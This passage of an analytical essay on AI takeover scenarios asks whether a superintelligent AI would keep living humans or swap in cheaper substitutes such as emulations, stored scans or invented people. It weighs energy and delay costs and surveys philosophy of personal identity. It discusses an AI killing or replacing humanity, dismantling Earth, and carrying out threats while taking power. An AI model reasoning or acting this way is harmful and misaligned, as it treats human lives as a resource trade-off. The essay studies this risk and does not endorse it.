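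A miniature human with a normal brain couldn't save even that much energy, because the brain alone uses 20 watts. Kleiber's rule describes animals whose organs are in ordinary proportion. If the brain shrank along with everything else, it would weigh about 135 grams, around a third as much as a chimpanzee's. If the AI kept the brain at full size and shrank the rest of the body according to the rule, the total would be about 30 watts, less than a threefold saving.

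Perhaps people could manage with less brain. To stop severe epileptic seizures, surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain. Many of these children go on to walk, talk and attend school, though usually with some disability. With half a brain, the 7-kilogram person would need about 20 watts, a quarter of the original figure.

Much larger energy savings would make the brain too small for a human mind. To use a hundred times less energy under Kleiber's rule, a person would have to weigh about 150 grams, roughly 460 times less than normal. A brain that kept its 2% share of body weight would weigh 3 grams. If its neurons were packed as densely as a mouse's, it would have about half a billion of them, compared with 86 billion in a normal human brain. Miniature people would also need air, warmth and food, so shrinking them is the least promising of the substitutes.

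### What could be left out

Simplifying a human can save far more. The body is the easiest part to remove. A living brain in a vat would use 20 watts plus whatever its life support needed, so the AI could save up to four-fifths of the power a whole person uses without simulating anything. In an emulation, leaving out the muscles saves about 10^14 FLOP/s, and leaving out the scenery saves several times more.

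The AI could also remove the ability to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that an emulation whose connections never changed would be severely confused and unable to form lasting new memories. In their spiking model, each connection takes eight bytes, four to record where it leads and four for its changing state, so freezing the state would save only half the storage at most.

Dropping a person's existing memories could save much more, because the AI would no longer need a particular brain's wiring. In 2005 Izhikevich ran a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 connections on 27 processors. His program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the method unsuitable for emulation, since it can't hold the wiring that makes one person's brain different from another's. That wouldn't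 matter to an AI that wanted a human brain but didn't care whose. The human genome, the closest thing we have to a recipe for a brain, fits in less than a gigabyte. Sandberg and Bostrom's model of the currents in one adult's brain takes 10,000 terabytes, more than ten million times as much.

An imitation might not need a brain at all. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish imitating a person's output from emulating what produced it, using the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but it would probably make up any childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. A model with a trillion parameters takes about two operations per parameter for each fragment of a word, so it needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to produce ten fragments a second. That takes about 20 watts on current chips at full efficiency, the same as a brain, and a model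 a hundred times smaller would need a fifth of a watt. If an AI would accept a convincing conversation partner as a human, it could already have one that uses less power than a living person.

Reducing the population saves more power than any of this engineering. Moving from 2026 chips to the Landauer limit cuts the power per person by a factor of about 350,000, while keeping one person instead of eight billion cuts the total power by a factor of eight billion.

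Finally, the AI could store people without running them. A stored scan needs power only for occasional copying and repair. A 10,000-terabyte scan would fill more than 300 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, weighing over 200 kilograms in total, about three times as much as the person. At two bits per chemical letter, DNA could hold the same scan in about 22 millionths of a gram, and scans of everyone now alive in about 180 kilograms. Raw microscope images of one brain take far more space, between 1 and 1.4 zettabytes, but would still fit in 2 or 3 grams of DNA.

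An AI could also choose something between running a person continuously and only storing them. It could wake each person for a day every thousand years, or for a second every million, and combine this with a smaller population, duller scenery and simpler neurons. The minimum depends on what the AI counts as a human rather than on engineering. If a human must have every current in every neuron, then unless reversible computers work, the version that needs the least power may be a living brain, which uses 20 watts. If a stored file is enough, whether or not anyone would call that survival, the whole of humanity fits in a cupboard and needs almost no electricity.

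## What keeping real humans would cost

A living person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10^26 watts. An AI that captured all of the Sun's output could power all those human bodies with about 2 parts in 10^15 of it. If the AI grew their food in ordinary fields, which takes around 10 kilowatts of sunlight per person, the share would rise to about 2 parts in 10^13. Numbers like these are the basis for the reply that real people use so little that no substitute could save the AI anything worth having.

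Keeping the Earth going as well takes more sunlight, because the planet intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Soares and Yudkowsky describe two practical difficulties in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, another page of their book's online supplement. Solar collectors closer to the Sun than Earth orbit faster than Earth does, so leaving a few out wouldn't keep a gap in front of the planet. Infrared from the collectors would also cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

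The gap would also have to be wide, because the Sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth. For people on Earth to see all of the Sun, a gap at Mercury's distance would have to take up more than a hundred-thousandth of the sphere, about 30,000 times the fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth. The AI could avoid most of that waste by catching all the light and shining some back to Earth. If a fifth of the energy it set aside for this reached Earth as light, the planet would use about 2 parts in a billion of the Sun's output.

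### Why time costs more than power

Greenblatt thinks the main drawback of sparing people, for an AI, is delay. In the comments under his notes for Redwood Research, he says that giving humans a whole star would take far less than 10^−20 of what a patient AI could eventually reach, which is negligible compared with what it would lose by waiting even a few weeks for them. Soares and Yudkowsky also give time as the reason an AI would use up the Earth instead of working around it.

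An AI that wants as many resources as possible would build factories that build more factories. If it stops for a month, everything afterwards happens a month later, including the launch of its probes to other galaxies. During that month, the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies permanently out of reach.

The AI might have to stop expanding industry on Earth because factories give off heat. Civilisation now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. After six doublings, the heat released would equal about 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs and warm the surface by around 0.7°C. After between twelve and thirteen doublings, it would match the absorbed sunlight and raise the average surface temperature to about 70°C, even without the extra warming from water vapour. If industry doubled every month, it would reach that point in about a year. To keep people alive, the AI would need to have moved its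 industry into space or put them somewhere cool by then.

Greenblatt describes how the AI could do the second. It would expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then build them and move everyone in. If the environment was becoming deadly before everyone was inside, it would pause, and resume expanding once they were. He thinks this would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Doing more of the growth in space and leaving the Earth habitable would delay it by less than three years and probably less than one. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. He added that the delay would be hours or days in the very fast scenarios that he associates with MIRI and finds implausible.

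These estimates are guesses about industries nobody has built. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes worried that the AI would lose much more time if it had to start with the Moon and then Mercury instead of dismantling the Earth. Another pointed out that an AI that also cared about whales and chimpanzees would have far more to protect, and would have to untangle whole ecosystems to do it. Greenblatt thought it fairly natural for an AI to care more about what humans want.

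### Galaxies lost to delay

We can check his figures against what cosmologists know about the expansion. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the limit of what we could ever affect at about 16.5 billion light years away, in today's distances, with roughly 20 billion galaxies inside it. That limit shrinks by about one light year for each year of waiting. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the share lost each year is about

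3 × 1/(16.5 billion) = 1.8 × 10^−10

or one part in 5.5 billion.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 1.2 × 10^−13 |
| 2 days | 10^−12 (a trillionth) |
| 1 month | 1.5 × 10^−11 |
| 1 year | 1.8 × 10^−10 |
| 3 years | 5.5 × 10^−10 |
| 5.5 years | 10^−9 (a billionth) |

In *Eternity in Six Hours*, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg (2013) count fewer reachable galaxies than Ord does. They find about 4 billion within reach of probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light, and a little over 100 million at half the speed of light. On their count, fewer than one galaxy is lost each year, compared with three or four on Ord's, but the share lost each year is about the same.

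Greenblatt estimated that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. That estimate holds up well, since even his three-year delay to the AI's expansion would lose only about half a billionth. His estimate for emulations, something like a trillionth, looks less secure. A two-day delay would lose that much, so the AI would have to scan eight billion people without delaying its expansion by more than two days.

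If scanning everyone took a month, it would delay the AI as much as a month spent building shelters. Greenblatt had allowed that physical survival might require the AI to give up as much as a thousand times more than emulation would. But in the same discussion he said that the two delays seemed comparable, in which case emulating people would save the AI very little. Substituting invented people would clearly save time, because the AI could create them long after its probes had left.

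All of this assumes an AI that wants other galaxies. An AI that only wants to build things around the Sun would lose nothing by giving up a galaxy. But if it needed rock and metal, it would give up a lot by leaving the Earth alone, because the Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. A slight preference for keeping humans would be far too weak to outweigh that. The AI could still keep the people themselves, because at eight tonnes of supplies and shelter each, they would need only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass.

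### The break-even point

In the earlier model, an AI keeps real people if two conditions hold. The weight of its preference, w, must be greater than r, the share of resources real people take. Its discount on the substitute must also be greater than (r − s)/w, where s is the substitute's share. The example there set r to a billionth, which matches Greenblatt's upper limit for preserving the Earth, and s to a trillionth for a simulation, which matches his rough figure for emulations. The table below keeps s at a trillionth and adds two values of r based on the galaxies lost.

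| How real people survive | Share they take | Discount needed if w = 10^−6 | If w = 10^−9 | If w = 10^−12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On Earth, at Greenblatt's upper limit | 10^−9 | 0.1% | 99.9% | Real people lose |
| On Earth, after a one-year delay | 1.8 × 10^−10 | 0.02% | 18% | Real people lose |
| In shelters, after a one-month delay | 1.5 × 10^−11 | 0.001% | 1.4% | Real people lose |

At a weight of a millionth, a tiny discount is enough to save real people in every row. At a billionth, the discount needed depends heavily on the delay. With Greenblatt's upper limit, the AI has to consider the emulation almost worthless just to break even on keeping real people. With a month's delay, a discount of 1.4% is enough. At a trillionth, the AI can't justify the delay, so real people die whether or not there is a substitute.

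Christiano told Soares something similar in 2023. Soares had been considering whether to warn his readers that an AI might store people's brains and run them later instead of killing everyone. Christiano replied that this distinction mattered if the AI's kindness was around a trillionth, but that at a billionth he didn't think the humans had to die. The table supports him if the delay is a year or less and the AI sees a real difference between a person and a copy, as an AI that was kind in Christiano's sense would.

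Speed helps people here, although it usually counts against them in arguments about AI risk. If the AI could build shelters so fast that it lost only six hours, keeping real people would take 1.2 × 10^−13 of its resources. Even an AI that gave humans a weight of a trillionth would then keep them, provided it discounted any substitute by more than about 12%.

The delay also happens only once. After people are safe in shelters and the probes have left, replacing them with emulations wouldn't recover any galaxies lost to the delay. It would save only their upkeep, and Greenblatt puts even a whole star below 10^−20 of the available resources. An AI that gave humans a weight of a trillionth would then leave real people alone if it valued emulations even one part in a hundred million less. So if real people survive the first few years, an AI that wants one human population has hardly any reason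 to replace them, but an AI that wants as many humans as possible still does, since it could run far more emulated humans on that star.

### Whether the AI would give up anything

Even if keeping real humans took only a small share of an AI's resources, the AI would need a reason to spend them that way. Yudkowsky makes this point by comparing the AI to Bernard Arnault, a billionaire who won't send you $77. If Arnault gave $77 to one random goal after another, Yudkowsky points out, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and there are many more possible goals than that. So although Arnault can afford to fund your goal, he also has to want it.

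Some commenters thought the comparison was unfair to the hopeful side. One estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, or around 0.1% of his wealth, which is over a million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Another said that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. A third pointed out that Arnault would soon be poor if he gave everyone $77, whereas the AI would have to spare only one Earth. This commenter guessed that Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

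Somebody else replied that humanity might not be the only candidate, since about a hundred generations of obsolete AIs might each want an Earth and have as good a claim to one as we do. Another commenter responded that humans already exist, so the AI has to decide what happens to them, while it can avoid deciding about most of the other things it might care about. It could easily never think of building a home for its retired predecessors, but it would almost certainly notice eight billion people living where it wants to build.

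These replies make it more plausible that an AI would care slightly, but they don't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about an AI with no interest in humans. In the model, such an AI has a weight of zero, so it won't give up even two parts in 10^15.

Soares and Yudkowsky make the same point in the supplement with a pile of forty-one stones. You could keep one in your house at almost no expense, but you almost certainly don't. Most people also wouldn't bother to give spare sugar to the nearest anthill. Ants usually get along fine without being fed, but if the AI has taken the sunlight, people will die when it ignores them, much as ants can die when someone builds a patio over their nest.

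If Anyone Builds It goes slightly too far in concluding that the AI would need to care about keeping people alive more than about everything else it could do with 800 gigawatts. An AI with a whole star would presumably power its favourite projects first, so people would be competing only with whatever it would do with the last 800 gigawatts, which might matter much less to it. But if the AI's main aim never has diminishing returns, the last 800 gigawatts are worth as much to it as the first, and Soares and Yudkowsky are right.

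### Large amounts and small shares

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted that the loss from delay was small as a share of the total, but still thought it was very large because the AI would lose so many galaxies. By Ord's count, a year's delay loses three or four. If each had as many stars as the Milky Way, taken here as a hundred billion, that would be about 45 stars for every person alive. This is a huge amount of matter to give up for a species that the AI hardly cares about. An AI willing to give up only a fixed amount for humans, instead of the fixed share that Greenblatt predicts, would probably refuse to delay.

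The same commenter had doubted that keeping people alive would take only a thousand times as many resources as storing them. Supporting generation after generation at a decent standard of living seemed to require far more than storing people and perhaps waking them up if somebody offered to trade for them. Greenblatt answered that long-term upkeep was the negligible part. The commenter came to think that the main questions were how much the AI would slow down at the start and how much it would value what it lost, and agreed that leaving humans one star wasn't a big sacrifice, provided they couldn't interfere with the AI's other plans.

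Another commenter estimated how much computing the AI would give up for each person. The commenter took 10^35 operations a second as a plausible lower bound for what a kilogram of matter could eventually do, and allowed each person 100 times their own weight in supplies, or about eight tonnes. For each second of one person's life, the AI would give up about 10^39 operations, equal to roughly three billion years of work by all existing computers. The commenter thought this sent the idea of living humans surviving a takeover "straight out of window".

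The number is so large only because every kilogram in this example can do 10^35 operations a second, including every kilogram the AI keeps for itself. The 10^35 cancels out when we calculate the share of the AI's resources that each person uses, so a better computer would raise the number of operations per person without changing that share. The share is eight tonnes divided by the mass of all the AI's matter. For eight billion people, the total is about 2 parts in 10^14 of the mass of the planets, and much less if the AI can use the Sun as well.

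### When a month is expensive

The estimates so far are for a patient AI with no rivals and nothing to fear, and Greenblatt says small motivations might fail without those conditions. He gives the example of an AI impatient enough that a month's delay loses it more than a millionth of the value it would otherwise get. This doesn't require much impatience. If the AI discounts future value at a rate of δ a year, a short delay of T years loses it a fraction of about δ·T. A month's delay loses it a millionth when δ is only 0.0012% a year, and about 0.4% when δ is 5% a year, an ordinary rate for a human investor.

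An AI that impatient would need to weight humans at 0.4% to accept even the month's delay for shelters. It wouldn't wait two days to scan them either, since it would lose 0.03% of the value it could otherwise get. If its weight was a millionth, it would satisfy its concern for humans only in ways that didn't delay it, such as by creating invented people. Greenblatt replies that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they want may have lost its value by the time they win. He adds that they are more likely to accept a deal from humans. That makes the case rarer, but it doesn't help people if an impatient AI takes over anyway.

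An AI can lose even more from a delay if it has a rival. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every month, and that each will end up with a share of the universe in proportion to its size. If one pauses for a month, it will be half the size of its rival and get a third of the universe instead of half. Even a two-day pause reduces its share from 50% to about 48.9%. That loss is more than a hundredth of the universe, about ten billion times what the AI would lose from the same pause without a rival.

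Christiano thought that conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive lead quickly. Rivals could also agree to pause together, so that neither gained on the other and each lost only its share of the galaxies. But AIs that are good at making agreements might make a different one. A commenter on Soares's post suggested that they might divide up the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

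Redwood Research's estimate of under a billionth leaves out the risk to the AI of sparing people before its power is secure. If leaving them alive raises the chance that it loses by one in a million, its expected loss is a millionth of everything it hoped to gain, a thousand times Greenblatt's upper limit for preserving the Earth. An AI that gave people a weight of a millionth would then no longer have enough reason to spare them. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them building a rival superintelligence.

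How much this matters depends on how powerful the AI is. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep its chance of serious trouble from humans far below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. One commenter suggested giving every person several superintelligent guards. Ten one-kilowatt guards per person would bring the total power use to about 2 parts in 10^13 of the Sun's output. A weaker AI couldn't do this, and Christiano expected that weak AIs might kill a lot of people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats. Greenblatt agreed that killing people might help an AI win, but thought that killing fewer could be useful if it still needed human allies.

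He noted that the risk is the same whether the AI wants people in bodies or as emulations, since either way it has to avoid killing them while gaining power. Counting this risk narrows the gap between the two options. An AI content with invented people can avoid the risk entirely, because it can make them after everyone now alive is dead.

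## Care for these people or for people in general

An AI that lets everyone die and then makes new people has got what it wanted if it only wanted there to be people, but has failed completely if it wanted the people who died. English often uses the same words for both wants, so philosophers distinguish them with two Latin labels. Care for particular individuals is *de re* ("about the thing"), and care that there be someone who fits a description is *de dicto* ("about what is said"). Philosophers also use the labels in debates about necessity, where *De Re et De Dicto* finds the distinction in Aquinas.

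### A boat and a man in a brown hat

W. V. Quine applied the distinction to wants and beliefs in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes* (1956), though he used the words "relational" and "notional". His example is somebody who says "I want a sloop", which is a kind of sailing boat. This person may have a certain sloop in mind, or may seek "mere relief from slooplessness". The two wants are:

- there is a sloop that I wish to have;
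- I wish that I had some sloop or other.

A friend who turns up with a different boat has satisfied only the person who wanted some sloop or other. For an AI that cares about humans, the two wants become:

- for each person now alive, the AI wants that person to flourish;
- the AI wants there to be people who flourish.

New people can satisfy care for people in general (de dicto) but not care for these particular people (de re). In the model, de re care puts a discount of 1 on any stranger, so the AI prefers real people to strangers whenever it cares enough to spare them at all. Such an AI also loses its largest possible saving, which came from keeping one person instead of eight billion, and it can't let its industry kill everyone and make some humans later.

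De re care, or care for particular individuals, can be weak. Someone might refuse to swap a grandfather's watch for an identical one, yet sell it for ten thousand pounds. An AI could likewise refuse every substitute for the people now alive, yet give them up for an extra month of industrial growth. It might also care about only some of them, such as its developers.

Quine also showed how de re attitudes can go wrong. In his example, Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and thinks he is a spy. Ralph also knows of a respected grey-haired man, whom he once saw at the beach, and is sure that this man is no spy. Both men are Bernard J. Ortcutt. Quine concluded that Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he isn't, without contradicting himself. An AI could make a similar mistake if it cared for someone it knew from years of conversation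 but didn't recognise her among the people in the way of a new factory. A superintelligence would presumably make few mistakes of this kind about living people, but it would have to decide whether an emulation of someone was the same person in another form or somebody new.

### Better for whoever it turns out to be

Some jobs call for de dicto care. *Defending the de dicto approach to the non-identity problem* (Räsänen, 2023) quotes a case from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Tess, a state safety officer, introduces tough seat belt rules and finds a year later that injuries in car accidents have become less severe. A critic tells her that she has made things much worse for the past year's victims, because accidents depend on split-second timing and most of them would never have crashed if they hadn't spent five seconds fastening their seat belts.

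The critic may be right about those individuals, but Hare thinks Tess has done her job. She made things de dicto better for accident victims, meaning better for whoever the victims turned out to be. On his website, Hare says that we should sometimes look past how things would have gone for you and ask how they would have gone for whoever had taken your place, including someone who never comes to exist.

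An AI could think about humanity as Tess thinks about accident victims, and see replacing the present people with happier ones as an improvement. In Räsänen's account of his objections, David Boonin points out that Tess's aim is ambiguous. She could want the victims to lose less health in the accident, or to have more health after it. If she wanted only the second, she could succeed by steering accidents towards fitter people. Boonin compares this to a new doctor with twice as many applicants as places, who does what is best for "my patients" by accepting only the healthiest.

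Räsänen still thinks that health afterwards is sometimes the right measure. Suppose an inspector must send infected water either to a rich district, where victims' health would fall from 100 to 90, or to a poor one, where it would fall from 80 to 75. Räsänen would send it to the rich district because the victims there would end up healthier, even though they would lose more. Räsänen thinks the doctor's case is different because the doctor is handing out benefits, while the inspector is protecting people from harm.

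Räsänen uses this to discuss which embryo a parent should choose, when no child exists yet who could be made worse off by the choice. The same measure has very different results when applied to people who are already alive. Suppose everyone has a wellbeing of 80, and an AI can replace them with the same number of new people at 100. The replacement is a gain of 20 points per person if the AI considers only how well off the humans are afterwards. But if it considers what happens to each person, eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and nobody who existed beforehand gains anything.

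### Refusing something better

Most people would refuse to exchange some of the things they value, even for something better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist. He argues that someone can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to them. Neither reason applies to a replacement. *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of his essays (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), describes the bias as not absolute.

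Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thought this person treated the statue as a mere container for beauty. Nebel compares the attitude to one in Plato's *Symposium*, where Diotima argues that the beauty of one person is the same as the beauty of another, so we should love beauty itself. An AI that loved humanity in this way might want many humans to exist without being attached to any particular person.

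Nebel doubts that Cohen has found the right reason to object. You could value one of Princess Diana's dresses for its own sake and still not much mind swapping it for another of hers. Cohen's rule also has trouble with things already lost. If we had a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could recover the lost original by destroying the forgery, Nebel thinks we would have reason to do so. Cohen's rule instead gives us a reason to keep the forgery, because it exists and has some value. An AI that followed the rule would protect living people from being replaced today. But if an earlier AI had already replaced everyone, the later AI would have a reason to keep the substitutes and no reason to bring the people back.

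Samuel Scheffler thinks the reason to keep something depends on the valuer's attachment to it. Nebel explains that, on this view, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with a replacement that doesn't exist yet. An AI with such attachments would have a reason to keep the people it knew, but it might know only a fraction of those now alive. Nebel prefers to limit the bias to valuable things whose lives or existence can go well or badly for them, and to base it on concern for their good. This covers every living person, whether or not the AI has met them.

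Philosophers who write about love have a similar problem. If you love someone for her wit and kindness, you seem to have a reason to leave her for someone wittier and kinder. Niko Kolodny answers that your relationship with her is a reason for loving her. A perfect double would have her wit, but wouldn't have spent the last twenty years with you. Christopher Grau also emphasises history to explain why we treat people as irreplaceable. David Velleman instead appeals to Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Things with a price can replace one another, but people have dignity, so two people can have equal worth without either being an acceptable substitute for the other.

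Kolodny's account would protect people an AI had a relationship with, such as its users, but leave out most of humanity. Velleman's account could protect strangers too. It would give simulated people the same protection once they existed, if they were people at all, but an AI that respected everyone's dignity wouldn't kill living people to create them.

### The case for replacement

Classical utilitarians think we should produce as much wellbeing as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that, on this theory, the total matters regardless of who does or will exist. For them, a death is bad because of the wellbeing lost, including that of friends and relatives, and a new person with a good enough life can make up for it. Nebel says such a utilitarian can therefore think we are sometimes morally required to end a worthwhile life to create another.

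Peter Singer discussed this reasoning in connection with farm animals, where philosophers call it the replaceability argument. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a pig that has had a pleasant life, then raises an equally happy one that would not otherwise have existed. A utilitarian can conclude that the second pig makes up for the loss of the first. Singer thought the argument might apply to animals with no sense of their own future, but resisted applying it to people, because they have wishes about their future that another person's happiness doesn't fulfil. An AI that cared only about total wellbeing would not have this reason to keep existing people, and would replace them whenever it could get more wellbeing from the same resources.

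In *The ethics of morphing*, Hare tries to argue from care for particular people to trade-offs between different people. *Anti-Haecceitism and Personal Concerns* (2011), a blog post that criticises the argument, illustrates it with a boy called Jack. In another possible world, a happier girl called Jill takes Jack's place. In a third, the child is Janus, a mixture of the two whose happiness is somewhere in between. Janus is similar enough to Jack to count as a better-off Jack, and Jill is similar enough to Janus to count as a better-off Janus. So someone who wanted the best for the child in each case would prefer Janus to Jack and Jill to Janus, and would seem to have to prefer Jill to Jack.

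A parent could reply that it matters which child actually exists. If Jack does, then Janus is a happier Jack but Jill is somebody else, so the parent can prefer Janus without also preferring Jill. Hare answers that a rational preference depends only on the qualities of each outcome. He calls people "loopy" if they have heard every qualitative fact and still need to know which individual is involved.

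The post's best answer is a thought experiment about a universe with two exactly matching halves. You live in one half with your child, and a duplicate of your child lives in the other. Only one of the two children will suffer. You would rather your child suffered a little than a lot, but you might not prefer your child suffering a little to the duplicate suffering a lot. The two outcomes in which a child suffers a lot have exactly the same qualities, but you can still care which one happens because you know which child is yours.

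The answer shows that de re care can be rational without assuming any mysterious essence of a person. The parent only needs a way to pick out the child who is here. But an AI that cared about particular people might still replace them gradually. It could simplify everyone a little each year, check that they were close enough to how they were the year before, and end up with beings who had almost nothing in common with the original people. To avoid this, it would have to compare them with the original people each time.

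### Whether a copy is the same person

De re care for Jack rules out replacing him with a stranger, but a sufficiently faithful emulation of Jack might be Jack. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's brain and body on Earth while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers entering the booth and carries on with the traveller's life. In the "branch-line" case, an improved scanner no longer destroys the traveller but damages his heart. He can talk to his replica on Mars, but will die within days.

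On a psychological view, a later person is Jack if a chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and traits connects the two. Parfit defined continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connections, where connections are strong if there are at least half as many as normally hold from one day to the next. If any cause of continuity will do, the traveller who uses the ordinary teletransporter survives and arrives on Mars. In the branch-line case, the original man is still on Earth, so he and the replica are two different people. Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters, and that having a replica who carries on your life is about as good as ordinary survival.

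On a bodily view, the replica is someone new who merely seems to remember the traveller's life. Eric Olson holds that each of us is a living animal, which the teletransporter destroys. Other philosophers think the brain has to survive. The roboticist Hans Moravec defended a pattern view, on which a person is a pattern of information and processes that different matter can carry. On that view, the traveller and the replica are the same person, at least until their lives diverge, much as two copies of a novel are the same novel.

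For some of the candidates, the table shows whether each view counts them as a particular living person, assuming that a running emulation has a mind.

| Candidate | Psychological view | Bodily view | Pattern view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | No | No | No |
| Emulation after a scan that destroyed the brain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emulation while the original is still alive | No, though Parfit thinks it preserves what matters | No | Yes, at first |
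| The person's living brain in a vat | Yes | Yes if the brain is enough, otherwise no | Yes |
| Stored scan that nobody runs | No | No | Only if a stored pattern is enough |
| Language model trained on the person's diary | Almost certainly not | No | Almost certainly not |

Greenblatt's definition of death in his notes for Redwood Research combines more than one of these views. He counts people as dead if an AI changes their preferences so much, without their informed consent, that they become extremely different, even if their bodies survive. Yet he accepts emulation for anyone who would be fine with it. He doesn't count humans the AI later creates who aren't really descended in some way from people now alive, so creating them wouldn't prevent extinction under his definition.

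Parfit thought that whether two people are the same can be an empty question. He described a simplified version of tests on patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. The patient faces a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right, and is asked to name the only colour visible. One hand writes "red" and the other writes "blue". Parfit then imagined that he could divide his own mind by raising an eyebrow. In a physics exam, he divides it for ten minutes to try two methods on a question, then reunites it. He thought that whether those ten minutes involved one person or two was an empty question, because both answers described the same outcome.

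If he is right, an AI could know everything about how an emulation worked and still not know whether it was Jack. It would have to decide which connections to Jack it cared about, such as his memories or his living body, and its training might not have determined the answer.

An AI that did think there was a correct answer might be unsure what it was, and would then discount the value of an emulation to reflect its doubt. If it assigns probability p to the emulation being the same person and sees no value in it otherwise, the discount is 1 − p. Under the invented figures, an AI with a weight of two billionths switches to emulations once p passes about 50%. If scanning everyone took as long as building shelters for them, the AI would keep people in their bodies even if it had much less doubt.

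### What a trained AI could care about

To care about particular people, an AI needs some way to refer to them. It could use their names, but most people's names probably appear rarely or never in its training data. It could refer to their location, as in "the people on this planet today", or to their history, as in "everyone who was alive when I took over". Both descriptions pick out particular people, and nobody the AI creates later can fit them. "The people who are alive" is less safe. If the AI works out again each year who that phrase covers, it can kill everyone, create a new population, and still satisfy its preference.

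An AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged can't make this distinction. One that scored the universe by its state on some future date could keep a group of people alive until then or build atom-for-atom duplicates the week before, and either group would add the same amount to the score. It would therefore choose whichever option left more resources for everything else. Greenblatt conceded that this kind of AI would have no reason to favour existing humans, and added that it would kill aliens for their matter in the same way.

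An AI that maximises a score can still favour existing people if their history affects the score. Sass (2021) similarly argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a consequentialist can explain many of Cohen's examples by treating historical significance as valuable in itself. An AI that valued lives continuing unbroken from before the takeover would have a reason to reject duplicates made afterwards.

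One participant in the discussion under Greenblatt's notes thought such a concern would be rare, at least among aliens who might offer the AI something in exchange for preserving humanity. The participant argued that the AI could rebuild the solar system later, and that insisting on the original one seemed weirdly specific. Collectors insist on an original painting over a perfect copy, so the concern isn't strange among humans, but this is weak evidence of what aliens or AIs would want.

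An AI that cares about the people now alive might, on reflection, come to care about people in general instead, and its care would then no longer protect those people from being replaced by substitutes. Greenblatt thought a similar change was likely in AIs whose training leaves them wanting to do something terrible to humans. On reflection, he thought, they would probably endorse something less specific than a concern with the people now alive, though he meant this as a reason to expect fewer deaths.

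Current training could encourage either kind of care. A chatbot learns to help whoever is typing, so it could come to care about whoever fills the role of user, much as the doctor cared about "my patients". But it also learns from a great deal of writing by people who would never accept a replacement for a child or a friend. It could learn from this writing what caring about someone involves, though it could also learn to describe that care without having it.

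Asking a chatbot whether it would replace Anna with someone happier mostly tests how it responds to a story, because it knows her only from the question. A better experiment would give an AI agent a long project with the same partner, then offer it two cheaper replacements, a copy of the partner with all the same records and a slightly more capable stranger. If the agent gave up some of its budget to avoid the stranger but accepted the copy, that would suggest it cared about its partner and considered the copy the same individual. An agent that spent extra to avoid both would be treating the original as irreplaceable, while one that accepted both might care only that somebody filled the role.

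## Whether caring what people want rules out substitutes

If an AI couldn't work out whether an emulation of Jack would still be Jack, it could ask him. If he said he would regard the scan as his death, an AI that gave his wishes any weight would have a reason not to scan him, even if it thought he was wrong about personal identity. Christiano's reply to Soares uses the same reasoning. He uses "kindness" to mean giving weight to what people want, and few people want an AI to kill and replace them.

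In the model, a kind AI would base its discount on a substitute on the views of the person it was thinking of replacing. The discount would be 1 for someone who considers emulation a kind of death and 0 for someone who would love to be uploaded.

### Alien visitors

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano objected to the idea that kindness goes badly unless it takes exactly the right form. He took Soares and Habryka to be implying that humans who set out to help fish would create a future that the fish, if they could see it, would find as objectionable as murder. He thought ordinary people would try something else if the creatures strongly disliked the help. He allowed that some utilitarians might, without much reflection, "help" humanity in a way most humans would find as bad as being murdered, but he thought this was unusual.

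Christiano then asked Soares to imagine humans on their way to visit a weaker species of alien. The aliens can communicate clearly, their preferences are strange but about as coherent as ours, and the humans have no reason to kill them. One alien thinks the humans seem to care a tiny bit about being nice and may leave the aliens a trillionth of the universe to live in. Another is certain that the humans will have strong opinions about alien society and will change it into something about as bad as death. Christiano thought the second alien was wrong about humans, because people who try to respect someone's preferences usually leave them some autonomy.

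Christiano added that humans could avoid killing all the aliens without working out their "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew more and were wiser. Soares answered that humans would have a hard time helping such aliens well without something like it. Both could be right, because it is much easier to find out that somebody objects to dying than to know what would be best for them, and the objection may be enough to rule out a substitute.

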